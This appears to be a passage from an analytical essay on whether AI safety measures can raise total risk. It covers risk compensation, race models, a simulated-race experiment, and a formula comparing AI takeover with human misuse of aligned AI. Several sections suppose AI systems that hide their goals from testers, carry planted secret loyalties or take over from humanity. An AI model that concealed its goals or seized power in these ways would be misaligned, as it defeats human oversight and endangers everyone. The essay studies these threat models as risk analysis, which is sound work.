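An overflow occurs only if the alarm fails and the operator also misses the high level, so this fault tree is coherent. If the alarm fails 10% of the time and the operator independently misses the level 5% of the time, the probability of an overflow is 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5%. The plant then buys an alarm that fails only 2% of the time. If the operator watches the gauge as closely as before, the probability drops to 0.1%. But an operator who trusts the new alarm may miss the level half the time, and the probability is then 0.02 × 0.5 = 1%, twice what it was with the old alarm.

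The risk rises whenever the operator's failure probability increases by a larger factor than the alarm's decreases. Here the alarm fails a fifth as often, but the operator fails ten times as often. Birnbaum's importance measure would not show this increase in risk, because it treats the operator's failure probability as fixed.

The remedy also differs from that for a non-coherent system. Gas builds up behind a closed valve for physical reasons, so an engineer has to change the pipeline. In the tank example, the operator only has to keep checking the gauge.

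Taking more risks in response to a safety measure is called risk compensation. *Notes on risk compensation* cites Peltzman's 1975 work as a seminal example. Modeling Cooperation, a group that models competition between AI developers, gives seatbelts and bicycle helmets as examples in *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance*. Risk compensation usually cancels only part of a measure's benefit, and people have to respond unusually strongly for the measure to raise risk overall.

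### The doomed climber

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, argue that many AI safety measures do backfire. They imagine a climber who is certain to fall. At four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but will not prevent the fall, so it turns a few broken bones into a likely death. Their argument about AI has four premises:

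1. **Certain failure:** a safety failure will occur. They suggest defining a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. **Getting worse:** the more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the outcome to be.
3. **Comparison:** we should expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we provide safety measures than if we don't.
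4. **Common decency:** if we expect an action to make things worse, we shouldn't take it.

If all four are true, people should not provide the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues present this argument as a puzzle because it seems sound but its conclusion is highly implausible. They exclude measures such as sterilizing surgical instruments, which does not make the instruments more dangerous over time.

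The climber's failure logic can be coherent. Let H mean that she climbs to a deadly height and S that she slips there. A fatal fall is then H AND S, and the chalk only makes H more likely. An analyst could instead assume that she always climbs to a deadly height when the chalk works. If C means that the chalk fails to help, a fatal fall is then NOT C AND S, which is non-coherent. Both fault trees can describe the same climb, but only the first allows for the possibility that she takes the chalk and stays at four feet. In AI development, H is developers' decision to build more powerful systems.

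The argument depends heavily on the premise that a failure is certain. Suppose the annual chance of a failure is constant, the damage a failure would do doubles every year, and the first failure ends development. The table gives the expected damage, with the damage from a first-year failure set to 1.

| Annual chance of failure | Expected damage if the danger never ends | Expected damage if the danger ends after three years |
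|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.33 | 1.25 |
| 60% | 3.00 | 1.46 |
| 30% | No limit | 1.31 |
| 10% | No limit | 0.60 |

If the danger never ends, failure is certain and better safety increases the expected damage, as Cappelen and colleagues argue. If the danger ends after three years, cutting the annual chance of failure from 80% to 60% still increases the expected damage, but cutting it from 80% to 10% reduces the expected damage by more than half and leaves a 73% chance that no failure happens.

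### Optimism, mitigation and holism

Optimists deny that failure is certain. Cappelen and colleagues reply that making disasters rarer isn't enough, because a longer wait makes the next one worse. Safety would have to improve faster than the danger grows, and they see three obstacles to this:

- **Bottlenecking:** safety measures depend on fallible people and devices, which limits how reliable they can be.
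- **The perfection barrier:** near-perfect safety needs very fine control, but a powerful system can do great damage almost at random.
- **Equilibrium fluctuation:** even if AI helps with safety as much as it adds to the danger, a brief imbalance could be disastrous.

These obstacles make failure more likely but not certain. If the annual chance of failure started at 10% and halved every year, the chance of ever failing would be only about 19%. Bottlenecking is the most serious of the three because it could keep the annual chance from falling below some minimum. Even a constant 0.1% a year makes failure almost certain if the danger lasts long enough. Optimists therefore have to show that the danger will end or keep shrinking.

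Another reply is to limit the damage from a failure instead of preventing it, as a safety net does for a fall. Cappelen and colleagues call this mitigation and expect it to meet the same obstacles. They add that it could affect when failures happen. Making the timing more variable can increase the expected damage even if the average date stays the same. Suppose a failure does 1 unit of damage in year one, and the damage doubles with each year it is delayed. A failure certain to come in year three does 4 units, while one equally likely to come in year one or year five does 8.5 on average.

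However, they concede that some measures both prevent and soften a fall. Handles fixed to the rock would help the climber go higher, but she could also grab them as she fell. They accept that climbing with handles could therefore be a great idea. Many AI safety measures may be like handles. A reliable way to shut a system down, for example, might encourage developers to build more powerful systems but would also limit the damage when one failed.

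Holists object to judging a safety measure by the first failure alone. In one example, a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and only the village can be saved. Saving it makes the first successful attack 15 times as deadly but reduces total deaths from 432,000 to 430,000. Cappelen and colleagues agree that saving the village is right, but reply that AI differs because no later catastrophe is certain. For example, a superintelligent AI might ignore humanity as people ignore ants.

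That reply creates a difficulty for their argument, because if a superintelligent AI might ignore humanity, a failure at a higher level of power is not always worse. The second premise is only about what to expect on average, so it could still be true, but it needs more support than the comparison with a climber provides.

Other holists hope that people will learn from a serious failure, or that the benefits of AI will outweigh the harm. Cappelen and colleagues answer that the same reasoning applies to each new climb, and that the long-term benefits are highly speculative. They admit they have no decisive reply to someone who thinks a severe first failure would end all climbing forever, while a mild one would not.

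Another objection is that halting development is also a safety measure. It corresponds to persuading the climber to come down. It does not raise the level of power at which AI first fails, so the comparison premise is false for a halt that lasts. Cappelen and colleagues themselves list a ban on some AI research among the policies their argument might support. The argument is better understood as a case against safety measures that make it easier to continue development, not against all safety measures.

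### Would fewer accidents make a ban less likely?

Safety measures might also make a halt harder to achieve. In a reply to critics of their work on "survival stories" (four ways humanity could survive), Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne recommend "accident leveraging", which means working very hard for a ban once an AI accident has happened. If a ban depends on accidents, preventing accidents could make a ban less likely.

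Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne stress that their proposal does not support causing accidents, or allowing them in the morally relevant sense. They also doubt that every kind of disruption would lead to a ban. Sterri and Skjelbred had suggested that rapid automation might cause enough unrest to bring one about, but Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne know of no good example of labor unrest leading to a permanent ban on automation, although New Jersey still forbids drivers to pump their own gasoline. Unrest in one country also does little to change policy in another, and AI becomes harder to remove as more of the economy depends on it.

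Their scheme is an AND gate, like the tank with the alarm. Suppose a ban has a 20% chance and, without one, alignment or human oversight would save humanity half the time. The chance of destruction is 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. Now suppose better safety measures raise the 50% to 60% but, by preventing accidents, cut the chance of a ban to 15%. The chance of destruction falls to 0.85 × 0.4 = 34%. Even if the measures cut the chance of a ban to zero, the chance of destruction would only return to 40%.

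With different numbers the measures could do net harm, but fewer accidents do not necessarily make a ban less likely. If Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne are right that safety measures delay the first failure and make it larger, that failure may also make a stronger case for a ban. Nobody has measured how the chance of a ban depends on the number and size of accidents.

### The race to build AI first

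Developers may take more risks because they have rivals. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn that a contest between the United States and China could become a race to the bottom on safety. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) give a simple mathematical model of how this could happen.

In the model, n teams compete. Each has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The winning team's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams, so if e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

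Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/μ. The cost is the extra chance of disaster in the 1/n of cases in which the team would have won anyway, or ε/n. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives

s = μ/(en),

or full safety if this is above 1. If every team knows every capability, the leader needs only enough speed to discourage the runner-up, and its safety level is its lead divided by e, again up to 1. With μ = 1, the chance of disaster is:

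| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Every team knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

Reducing enmity therefore makes the race safer. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) shows that firms could do this by agreeing in advance to donate part of the winner's profits. If two fully hostile firms pledged half, and valued the donations as much as their own profits, effective enmity would drop from 1 to 0.5. With all capabilities known, the chance of disaster would drop from 67% to 42%.

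Armstrong and colleagues found that ignorance is always safest, but later work complicates their comparison of private and public information. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* finds that public knowledge of capabilities is usually less risky than each state knowing only its own. States that discover a close race may drastically cut safety, but those that discover a wide gap compete less.

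Safety research can lower the risk of disaster in this model. A technique that halved the speed a team loses for each unit of safety would have the same effect as doubling μ, and a higher μ lowers the risk in every case that Armstrong and colleagues consider. For two fully hostile teams that know no capabilities, doubling μ from 0.5 to 1 lowers the chance of disaster from 75% to 50%. Competition still makes teams neglect safety, but in this model they neglect it less when it slows them down less. Better safety technology can raise the risk only if competitors have a more dangerous option that they are currently too cautious to use.

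### When safer technology tempts a cautious competitor

Modeling Cooperation describes a model of the tradeoff between safety and performance, by Trager, Bova and colleagues, in which a breakthrough makes AI safer at every level of performance. Firms can then keep the same performance and be safer, or build more powerful AI at about the same risk as before. Competition pushes them toward more powerful AI and can eliminate the entire safety benefit.

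A firm that already builds the most powerful AI it can cannot respond to better safety by building a more powerful one, so better safety always lowers its risk. Small safety improvements are therefore least likely to lower the risk from fairly cautious firms. Modeling Cooperation says total risk can even increase in this model, but only under restrictive assumptions that are "highly unlikely to apply in practice".

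Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary working paper, find such an increase in a model of two rival states. A simplified version with one decision shows the condition. A state can use a cautious version of a technology, which causes a disaster with probability δ₁ and wins the race with probability w₁, or a powerful version, with probabilities δ₀ and w₂. Winning is worth 0, losing −e and a disaster −1. The state chooses the powerful version if

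e(w₂ − w₁) > (1 − e)(δ₀ − δ₁).

The left side is the value of the extra chance of winning, and the right side is the harm from the extra disasters. With e = 0.4, δ₁ = 5%, w₁ = 30% and w₂ = 45%, the state switches to the powerful version when δ₀ falls below 15%.

| Chance that the powerful version causes a disaster | Version the state uses | Actual risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Cautious | 5% |
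| 12% | Powerful | 12% |
| 4% | Powerful | 4% |

Better safety technology therefore raises the risk if it makes the powerful version safe enough for the state to choose it, but not as safe as the cautious version was. The state still prefers this outcome, because it values the extra chance of winning more than it fears the added danger to itself. Its rival and the rest of the world bear much of the added risk.

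In the full model, both states learn more about the technology over time, and each can act now or wait. Stafford and colleagues prove that the same reversal occurs when the states are level at an intermediate stage of knowledge and the cautious version is moderately effective and safe enough. They also calculate an example in which one state leads, enmity is 0.3 and the cautious version has a 5% chance of disaster. Neither state uses its most powerful version if the powerful version's risk is above about 20%, but both always do if it is below about 17%. Cutting this risk from 21% to 16% would therefore make the race more dangerous. These results describe the safest outcome that the two states' incentives allow, so the effect does not depend on unusually reckless behavior.

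Higher enmity makes the race more dangerous but makes this effect less likely, because hostile states may already be using the powerful version. In the simplified example, a state with e = 0.6 would use it at any risk below 27.5%, so cutting the risk from 20% to 12% would reduce the danger without changing the state's choice.

Stafford and colleagues apply this to autonomous weapons, which major powers have held back from using without human control. Partial advances in safety might persuade governments to use them too early. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers sometimes wait to share safety results until these would cut the risk substantially, or work on making less powerful versions safer. But waiting has a downside if a rival is already using the dangerous version, because sharing the results would protect everyone at once.

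Modeling Cooperation's doubts about a net increase in risk leave open whether one could occur in this second model. Stafford and colleagues let states choose among only a few versions, so a small improvement in safety can cause a large change in behavior. Developers who can raise performance gradually would be more likely to cancel out part of the safety benefit than to add more risk than the improvement removed.

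### An experiment with a simulated race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants in a race and had them choose repeatedly between "Safe" development, which moved them forward 1 step, and "Unsafe" development, which moved them 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff. Each race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after every further round.

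Participants who won or tied also risked a setback. The chance of one rose with their own share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Lowering the maximum makes Unsafe choices less dangerous, so the experiment also tests risk compensation.

The researchers had predicted that participants would choose Safe more often when the maximum was higher, but they found no significant difference between the 60% and 90% groups. Participants' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices. From the second round on, the 10% group did not differ significantly from the others once the researchers took the state of the race into account.

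The other findings come from exploratory analyses of 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. Participants were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so, with odds about 1.8 times as high in the baseline case of the fullest regression. After both had chosen Safe, participants who were further ahead were less likely to switch to Unsafe. This effect was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the researchers left out first-round choices. For participants who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect of being ahead was slightly in the opposite direction. The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is therefore weaker than the evidence that people respond to their opponents.

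The results fit one prediction by Stafford and colleagues, that a capable competitor who falls behind in a hostile race may cut corners. They do not support strong risk compensation, because participants did not detectably take more risks when the maximum fell from 90% to 60%. But the setbacks in the experiment affected only the person who took the risk, while an AI disaster could harm everyone. A game played by pairs of volunteers is also limited evidence of how companies and governments would behave.

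### Speed and safety in a 2026 race model

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three labs during a "takeoff period". The period starts when AI automates machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. The monthly hazard, or rate at which a catastrophe would occur, is

[h + k × speed] × e^(−S).

Here h is the danger of using a model of a given capability, k is the danger of each further step in capability, and S is accumulated safety knowledge. In Gan's baseline, labs use 5% of their computing power for safety research. A year of this research multiplies the later hazard by about 0.36.

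In this model, racing labs finish the takeoff period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common limit on the share of computing power that goes to capability research, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 4.1%. If the labs race but each must spend 25% of its computing power on safety, the chance falls to 53.6%, so in the model more safety work helps even during a race, but much less than slowing down does.

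Slowing AI takeoff helps mainly because it gives safety knowledge time to grow. If the danger came only from having AI in use, and S depended only on the date, a slower takeoff would add months of exposure. A slowdown can therefore raise the risk even if nobody becomes careless.

The figures depend heavily on Gan's assumptions. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan set the strength of the competition so that racing labs would choose the assumed speed. The model shows how competition could produce such a fast race, but it does not measure the actual danger.

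Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed on September 29, 2026. The accord requires safety controls and audits but does not limit speed. Gan concludes that the accord would not slow the race, because each lab would gain as much from speeding up as before, but that the audits could reduce the risk by increasing safety efforts.

### Anthropic's release pause

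Risk compensation is hard to tell from a sensible safety rule, as a current case shows. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that Anthropic, the company Amodei heads, had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the aim is for safety and security measures to keep up with development.

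Better filters will allow Anthropic to release its models more widely, which gives more people the chance to misuse them. Suppose a limited release would lead to 1,000 harmful requests and the existing filters would miss 10% of them, so 100 would succeed. If general release led to 20,000 and better filters missed 1%, 200 would succeed. If they missed 0.2%, only 40 would. As with the alarm, the number that succeed falls only if the miss rate shrinks by a larger factor than the number of attempts grows.

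These invented figures also assume that Anthropic would keep the pause if it didn't have better filters. If competition eventually forced a general release with the old filters, 2,000 requests would succeed, and either improvement would be a large gain. The link between better filters and wider release is therefore not evidence that the net risk rises. Showing that it rises would require estimates of the number of harmful requests, the share that the filters miss, the harm from each success and what Anthropic would otherwise have done.

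The pause also differs from giving chalk to the climber, because Anthropic is holding back its models until the safeguards are better. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that Amodei wants a similar rule for the whole industry, which would block the training or use of models above certain capability levels unless safety and security improve to match. Such a rule could still backfire if officials set the standard too low, since developers might treat meeting it as permission to go as fast as they liked.

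Amodei also rejects the idea that building AI carries a fixed chance of disaster, so he would not accept that failure is certain. But Anthropic controls only its own choices. *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p doom*, a forum post, argues that safety research can hold back cautious labs while reckless ones ignore it and gain ground. In Gan's model, when one lab adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only partway, so the risk falls much less than it would under a rule for all labs.

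## What decides whether better alignment raises or lowers total risk

Even if nobody became more careless as AI got safer, better alignment could still raise or lower the total risk. Let s be the chance that alignment succeeds, t the chance of a catastrophe if it fails, and u the chance of a catastrophe if it succeeds. Alignment either fails or succeeds, so the total risk is

R = (1 − s)t + su = t + s(u − t).

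The slope of R in s is u − t, so better alignment raises the total risk if u is greater than t and lowers it if u is less than t. Similarly, the effect of a better isolation valve depended on whether ignition was more likely than a failed relief valve.

The following figures are invented:

| Illustration | s | Takeover risk, (1 − s)t | Misuse risk, su | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: t = 40%, u = 10% | 50% | 20% | 5% | 25% |
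| 1: t = 40%, u = 10% | 80% | 8% | 8% | 16% |
| 2: t = 10%, u = 25% | 50% | 5% | 12.5% | 17.5% |
| 2: t = 10%, u = 25% | 80% | 2% | 20% | 22% |

Misuse risk is proportional to s, so it grows by 60% in both illustrations. In the first, takeover risk falls by more than misuse risk rises, so the total drops from 25% to 16%. Better alignment can therefore make misuse more likely and still lower total risk.

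The formula holds only if t and u each include every catastrophe on their own branch. An AI takeover that begins with a human coup therefore counts toward t.

### Worlds that are safe only because nobody could control the AI

In the gas-detection system, a working logic unit seemed to cause harm only because the top event was defined too narrowly. The equivalent test for AI is whether failed alignment would also be catastrophic in every situation where successful alignment would be.

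If it would not, some worlds are safe only because nobody could control the AI. The existence of such worlds is still not enough to make u greater than t. Suppose that whether alignment succeeds is independent of T and U. Worlds where both hold end in catastrophe either way and cancel out, which leaves

u − t = P(U AND NOT T) − P(T AND NOT U).

So better alignment raises the total risk only if the worlds it would ruin are more likely than the worlds it would save.

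Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think that alignment could lead to catastrophe in some scenarios, because a plot to seize power requires at least some alignment. How much it requires depends on the context.

Tom Davidson, lead author of Forethought's study of coups, doubts that there are many worlds in which solving alignment makes a coup much more likely. In an August 2025 interview with Daniel Filan on the AXRP podcast, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, he argues that a plotter only needs to believe that the AI is aligned. On this view, solving alignment makes a coup much more likely only if people would otherwise have known that it was unsolved.

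Filan suggested that plotters might hold back even without that knowledge. A company head who plants a secret loyalty has learned that an AI can hide its goals, and should worry that it is also hiding some of its own. Someone with a comfortable life might not accept even a 5% chance that it is. Davidson replied that the company could test the AI in ways it had not trained the AI to pass. He added that a company already willing to release the AI would see little extra danger in the planted loyalty. But he accepted Filan's point that a plotter would have to spread the AI faster and more widely than a company otherwise would, so fear of misalignment offers some hope of deterring plotters.

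Suppose people would misuse an aligned AI in 20% of worlds. In three quarters of those worlds, a misaligned AI would fool them and take over, and in the rest, people would notice the misalignment and stop. Suppose also that a misaligned AI would take over in another 10% of worlds, where nobody would have misused an aligned one. Then t is 25% and u is 20%. Alignment therefore leads to catastrophe in 5% of worlds and prevents it in 10%, so it lowers total risk even though the failure structure is non-coherent.

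The result depends heavily on how visible misalignment is, because visible misalignment deters plotters and puts people on guard against a takeover. A technique that made AI look aligned without making it aligned would remove this protection and leave the original danger in place.

### Partial alignment

The total risk is a straight-line function of s because the formula allows only success or failure. If alignment comes in degrees, the risk can rise and then fall. These figures are also invented, and they treat takeover and misuse as mutually exclusive, so the two risks add:

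| Degree of alignment | Takeover | Misuse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 2% | 32% |
| Some | 25% | 15% | 40% |
| Full | 2% | 20% | 22% |

With some alignment, the AI follows orders well enough to be useful in a coup but often still has dangerous goals of its own. Total risk is therefore highest at this middle level. Each increase in alignment makes misuse more likely, but only the first raises total risk, because the probability of misuse rises by 13 percentage points while that of takeover falls by only 5.

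Under these figures, a research program certain to get from "none" to "some" would lower the expected risk only if it also had a better than 44% chance of reaching "full". Once the world had reached "some", any further progress toward "full" would help. Someone who thinks early progress was harmful could therefore still support more alignment research now.

Partial alignment could also be the safest level, as in Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's best case of an AI that neither takes over nor obeys a plotter. If the chance of takeover were then 5% and of misuse 4%, the total would be 9%, below the 22% for full alignment. The outcome depends on whether AI becomes useful to plotters before or after it stops being likely to take over.

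### Estimates of the two risks

Most published risk estimates combine takeover and misuse. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports AI researchers' answers to a 2023 survey question about the chance that future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The 1,321 answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The question does not distinguish disempowerment by AI from disempowerment by other people, or cases where alignment succeeds from cases where it fails.

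Individual forecasts have the same problem. In a discussion of misaligned AI, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's 2023 estimate of a 20% chance that AI turns out catastrophic, and Amodei's range of 10% to 25% for something going badly wrong on the scale of civilization. But *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) notes that Amodei's range includes intentional misuse, so it is not an estimate of takeover alone.

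None of these surveys and forecasts gives a usable number for t. Rendall and colleagues report that 40% of researchers in the 2023 survey saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI by 2043. That figure is about whether such AI will appear, so it bears more on s than on how often such AI would cause a catastrophe. They also quote Hadshar's conclusion from a 2023 review that the evidence does not justify extreme confidence that misaligned power-seeking is a large existential risk, or that it poses no such risk. Carlsmith's chain of conditional probabilities is closer in form to an estimate of t, but its third premise is that alignment is hard, not that it has failed.

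The evidence on u is no better. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after reading each other's reasons. The experts judged that power centralization had a more than 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by late 2030, even with practical countermeasures.

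That sounds close to u, but the definition of catastrophe is much broader. It includes a million deaths and "authoritarian lock-in", but also financial losses of $100 billion. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that these thresholds may not be equally severe, and that the figures summarize expert beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies. They also didn't ask the experts to assume that alignment had succeeded. Their figure of 21.5% for "dangerous capabilities" without new countermeasures can't be used for t either, because the category combines misuse, misalignment and accidents.

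80,000 Hours gives no probability for extreme power concentration, saying only that it is "high enough to be very concerning". It cites a forecast for one step toward it, a 30% chance that a G20 country will field a lethal AI weapon with no human in the loop by 2030. Such a weapon could make a coup easier, but most of the steps leading to a catastrophe would still have to happen.

Davidson made the most direct comparison in the AXRP interview, estimating a 10% chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States and roughly the same chance of AI takeover. Davidson called the coup figure "very made up" and based it on about two uncertain steps, each with a chance of around 40%. Davidson added that it should perhaps be higher, because either a company or the government could attempt a coup.

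Equal figures might seem to imply that alignment makes no difference. But these are the chances that each event happens at all, which correspond to su and (1 − s)t. To recover u and t, one has to divide by the chance that alignment succeeds or fails. If every coup happened with aligned AI and every AI takeover with misaligned AI, Davidson's figures would imply:

| Chance that alignment succeeds (s) | t | u | Effect of better alignment on total risk |
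|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12.5% | 50% | Raises it |
| 50% | 20% | 20% | None |
| 80% | 50% | 12.5% | Lowers it |

Someone who expects alignment to succeed can therefore accept both of Davidson's numbers and conclude that improving alignment further is valuable, while a pessimist about alignment could conclude the opposite. The calculation is only an illustration, because Davidson thinks some coups would happen with AI that only seems aligned, and because a coup in one country is not the same as a global catastrophe.

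### Is a human takeover worse than an AI takeover?

The formula so far counts every catastrophe as equally bad. If a takeover catastrophe does harm Dₜ and a misuse catastrophe does harm Dᵤ, the expected harm is

(1 − s)tDₜ + suDᵤ,

and better alignment reduces it if tDₜ is greater than uDᵤ. In the first illustration, t is four times u, so alignment would do net harm only if a misuse catastrophe were more than four times as bad as an AI takeover. In the second, alignment would do net good if an AI takeover were more than two and a half times as bad.

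In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson leans toward thinking that a human takeover would be worse. Davidson notes that people fall far short of their own moral standards. Evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty, whereas developers try to reward AI only for good behavior and can monitor it much more closely. Davidson thinks current models are more patient, honest and selfless than people.

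However, the relevant comparison is between an AI that would seize power and a person who would. Such people are more likely than average to be callous and self-obsessed. They may also want revenge or enjoy cruelty, which Davidson thinks is less likely of AI. An AI takeover would show that alignment had failed badly, but perhaps only in part, since developers might have given the AI decent values but failed to make it accept human control. Davidson also expects an AI capable of taking over to avoid disastrous blunders, though a human ruler who followed AI advice could avoid them too.

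Davidson lists several points on the other side. Future models may spend most of their training on automated tasks that reward productivity instead of kindness, so an AI that took over might use the future for something almost worthless to people. AI values are more uncertain than human ones, so a takeover by an AI would be stronger evidence that its values were bad than a takeover by a person would be. And a dictator whose power was completely secure would have less reason to mistreat anyone. 80,000 Hours also mentions this last possibility but does not find it very convincing, since spite and fanaticism would remain.

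In the online discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, readers objected that neural networks often learn goals quite different from those their trainers intended, and that people might not even recognize the goals of a more advanced system. They also objected that an AI takeover is much more likely to end in extinction, because almost no competent person wants humanity to die out. A defender of Davidson's view answered that nobody has ever had enough power to test this, since past conquerors still needed other people's cooperation. The reply was that extinction is final, while things may improve as long as some people survive under a tyrant.

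AI could make a tyranny long outlast its founder, so this reply is weaker than it would be for past dictatorships. It is still a good reason to consider extinction worse than most tyrannies.

Another objection concerns how hard alignment is. If it is easy, even an AI that takes over may have fairly good values, whereas if it is hard, a takeover is both more likely and worse. The good behavior of current models supports Davidson only to the extent that it would persist in future systems through more demanding training and once they gained great power.

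One participant pointed out that additional alignment work matters most if alignment would otherwise only just fail, so someone deciding whether to do that work should not use the average AI takeover as the comparison. An AI that only just failed to be aligned would be more likely to keep some human values, so the harm avoided might be smaller than in a typical takeover. Alignment research might also improve an AI's values even if it did not prevent a takeover, which would reduce Dₜ and count in favor of the research.

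These arguments do not give a usable ratio of Dᵤ to Dₜ. In a note to its profile, 80,000 Hours says it is not immediately obvious that either human or AI power concentration is much worse than the other, and that many scenarios would involve both.

### Are the two risks correlated?

The same weak safeguards could allow both kinds of catastrophe, so T and U may often hold together. This matters less for the slope than one might expect. Suppose T holds in 30% of worlds and U in 20%, and that neither affects whether alignment succeeds:

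| Outcome | T and U independent | U holds only when T does |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe whether or not alignment succeeds | 6% | 20% |
| Catastrophe only if alignment fails | 24% | 10% |
| Catastrophe only if alignment succeeds | 14% | 0% |

Successful alignment lowers total risk by 10 percentage points in both columns. In the first column, which assumes independence, alignment ruins 14% of worlds and saves 24%. In the second, it ruins none and saves 10%, so the failure structure is coherent. As long as t and u stay the same, correlation therefore changes how often alignment causes a catastrophe but not its net effect on risk.

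People also disagree about whether a human takeover would make an AI takeover less likely. A single ruler could end the race to build more powerful AI, and 80,000 Hours accepts that a developer without competitors would have less reason to skimp on safety. Suppose a human takeover would destroy 10% of the future's value but eliminate the risk of an AI takeover, which would destroy all of it. Preventing the human takeover would then do more harm than good if the chance of an AI takeover were otherwise above 10%.

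But a successful coup would also be evidence about alignment. Plotters who rely on AI have to give it great power, and they can't easily have people supervise it, because most people would oppose the plot. If the AI hands power to the plotters anyway, alignment was probably working, and an AI takeover was already unlikely. Such a coup mostly replaces futures in which nobody would have seized power. If the danger from AI in those futures was only 2%, the coup would reduce the future's value by 10% while avoiding an expected loss of 2%.

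This evidence is inconclusive, since a misaligned AI might leave a human leader in place as long as that was useful. The race might also continue between countries. According to 80,000 Hours, the struggle to concentrate power could itself raise the stakes and push people into risky bets, and it is unclear whether power concentration would reduce or increase other risks from AI.

### Gradual disempowerment

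Humanity could also lose control without a takeover or a coup. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that even incremental progress in AI could weaken human influence over the economy, culture and states. Votes and consumer choices may count for less as AI replaces human work and thought.

Researchers disagree about whether alignment would prevent this. Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, told 80,000 Hours that even AI aligned with particular people or groups could leave civilization heading toward outcomes nobody wants, such as growth for its own sake. Rendall and colleagues describe a similar pressure between states, in which systems that do not put power first lose influence to those that do. For example, two companies might both have obedient AI, but one lets its AI make every decision while the other waits for people to approve each one. If the first company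 always wins, people may lose control even though every AI did what its owner asked.

The opposing argument is that an aligned AI could compete just as hard for its owners and still let them decide what to do with the gains. Owners who want to keep their power could ask it which arrangements would make them lose control, and avoid those. Keeping people in charge would then require little sacrifice, unless each new generation of AI took long and expensive work to align. The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether alignment is a one-time burden for developers or keeps putting careful competitors at a disadvantage.

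The formula can also include gradual disempowerment in worlds that avoid a sudden catastrophe. In the first illustration, with t at 40% and u at 10%, suppose that people gradually lose control in 20% of those worlds, whether or not alignment succeeded. The total risk is then 1 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 52% if alignment fails and 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 28% if it succeeds. Alignment still lowers the risk, but by 24 percentage points instead of 30. If successful alignment led people to trust AI and hand over so much more to it that the gradual risk rose to 50%, the total risk with alignment would be 55%, 3 points higher than without it. If aligned advisers instead helped people keep control, alignment would lower the risk by more than 24 points.

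There is no usable estimate of how alignment changes this risk. Even if the optimists are right that some people would keep control, those people might be a small group of owners. 80,000 Hours notes that the forces that could disempower everyone could also disempower almost everyone and leave a few people with extreme power. Alignment would then have prevented gradual disempowerment by AI but not the concentration of power.
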